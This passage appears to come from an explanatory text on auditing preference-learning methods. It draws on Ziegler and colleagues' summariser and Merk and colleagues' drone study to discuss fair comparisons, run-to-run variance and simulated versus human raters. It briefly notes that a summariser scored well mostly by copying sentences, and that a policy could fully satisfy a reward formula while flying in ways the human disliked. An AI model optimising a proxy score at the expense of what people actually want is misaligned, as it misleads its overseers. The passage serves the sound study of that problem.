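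Ziegler and colleagues warned about having the same people train and judge a policy, and they checked some summaries themselves. Their online summariser was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles, mostly because it copied sentences. The starting policy was accurate on 6 of 30 in each set. The invented team could do a similar audit by having someone outside the rating group check 30 summaries against their articles and note any copying.

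### Judging a claimed saving

Research papers often claim that a method needs fewer answers from raters, but this is hard to interpret if the methods also differ in the number of rounds or the amount of computing. Suppose one method uses 20,000 comparisons in four rounds, while another reaches the same quality with 10,000 in 40 rounds. The second saves rating time, but it needs raters on ten times as many occasions and, if both methods refit on all the data so far, processes 205,000 comparisons instead of 50,000.

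A fair test gives both methods the same number of comparisons, rounds and training steps, and equal tuning effort. It should count every question a person saw, including skipped ones. Ziegler and colleagues included validation questions and repeats in their totals, but not the hidden questions used to find good raters.

The test also needs several training runs. Merk and colleagues compared their method with the older Preference PPO, using three runs of each and 1,000 simulated answers per run. Their method had an average reward of 382, with a standard deviation of 81, and Preference PPO had an average of 239, with a standard deviation of 158. Even if the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. If the true gap and spread match these figures, a reliable test would need about a dozen runs of each method.

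The same uncertainty affects claims about which part of a method helps. The researchers credit much of the improvement to a bonus for exploring where the reward models disagree. But in the drone task, adding this bonus lowered the average from 281 to 154, and then adding the resets raised it to 382. With three runs per version, these changes could be mostly due to chance.

How researchers choose the final policy also matters. For each run with simulated answers, Merk and colleagues reported the highest true reward reached at any point in training. A team that relies on people can't decide when to stop this way, because it has no true reward to check. In the experiment with human answers, the annotator chose which saved version of the policy to keep, which is closer to real use.

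### What simulated raters hid in a drone study

The drone study also compared a simulated rater with a person. The simulated rater was a hand-written formula that rewarded speed around a target circle and penalised leaving the circle's plane or giving jerky commands. In the human experiment, one annotator watched pairs of simulated flights and chose the better flight in each. Collecting 1,000 usable answers took 1,064 questions, and the whole process, including training, lasted 4 hours and 43 minutes.

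The formula and the annotator agreed on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), excluding 76 ties, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The annotator had also written the formula, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues suggest that people judge smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to put into a formula.

In the study's main result, which used simulated answers, the new method earned 88.4% as much reward as a policy trained directly on the formula, against 55.2% for Preference PPO. Because the formula both supplied the answers and measured the results, these percentages show how well each method recovered the formula. A policy could score 100% while flying in a way the annotator disliked.

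The annotator's answers were good enough to train a policy that flew repeated loops in simulation and then, without further training, on a real 220-gram drone. The annotator also taught a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a formula.

Other factors could partly explain why agreement was only 60.7%. The annotator couldn't see some things that the formula measured, such as the drone's control commands, and the camera angle affected how flights looked. According to the settings, half of the pairs came from cases where the reward models disagreed. Those pairs may have been unusually close, so agreement on ordinary pairs could be higher.

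The disagreements could also be random errors by the annotator, which repeated questions could test. If the formula matched the annotator's taste exactly and every disagreement were a random error, the annotator would give the same answer to a repeated question only about 52% of the time. If the annotator gave the same answer to 90 of 100 repeated questions, random error could explain only a small part of the disagreement, and the formula would be a poor substitute for the annotator.
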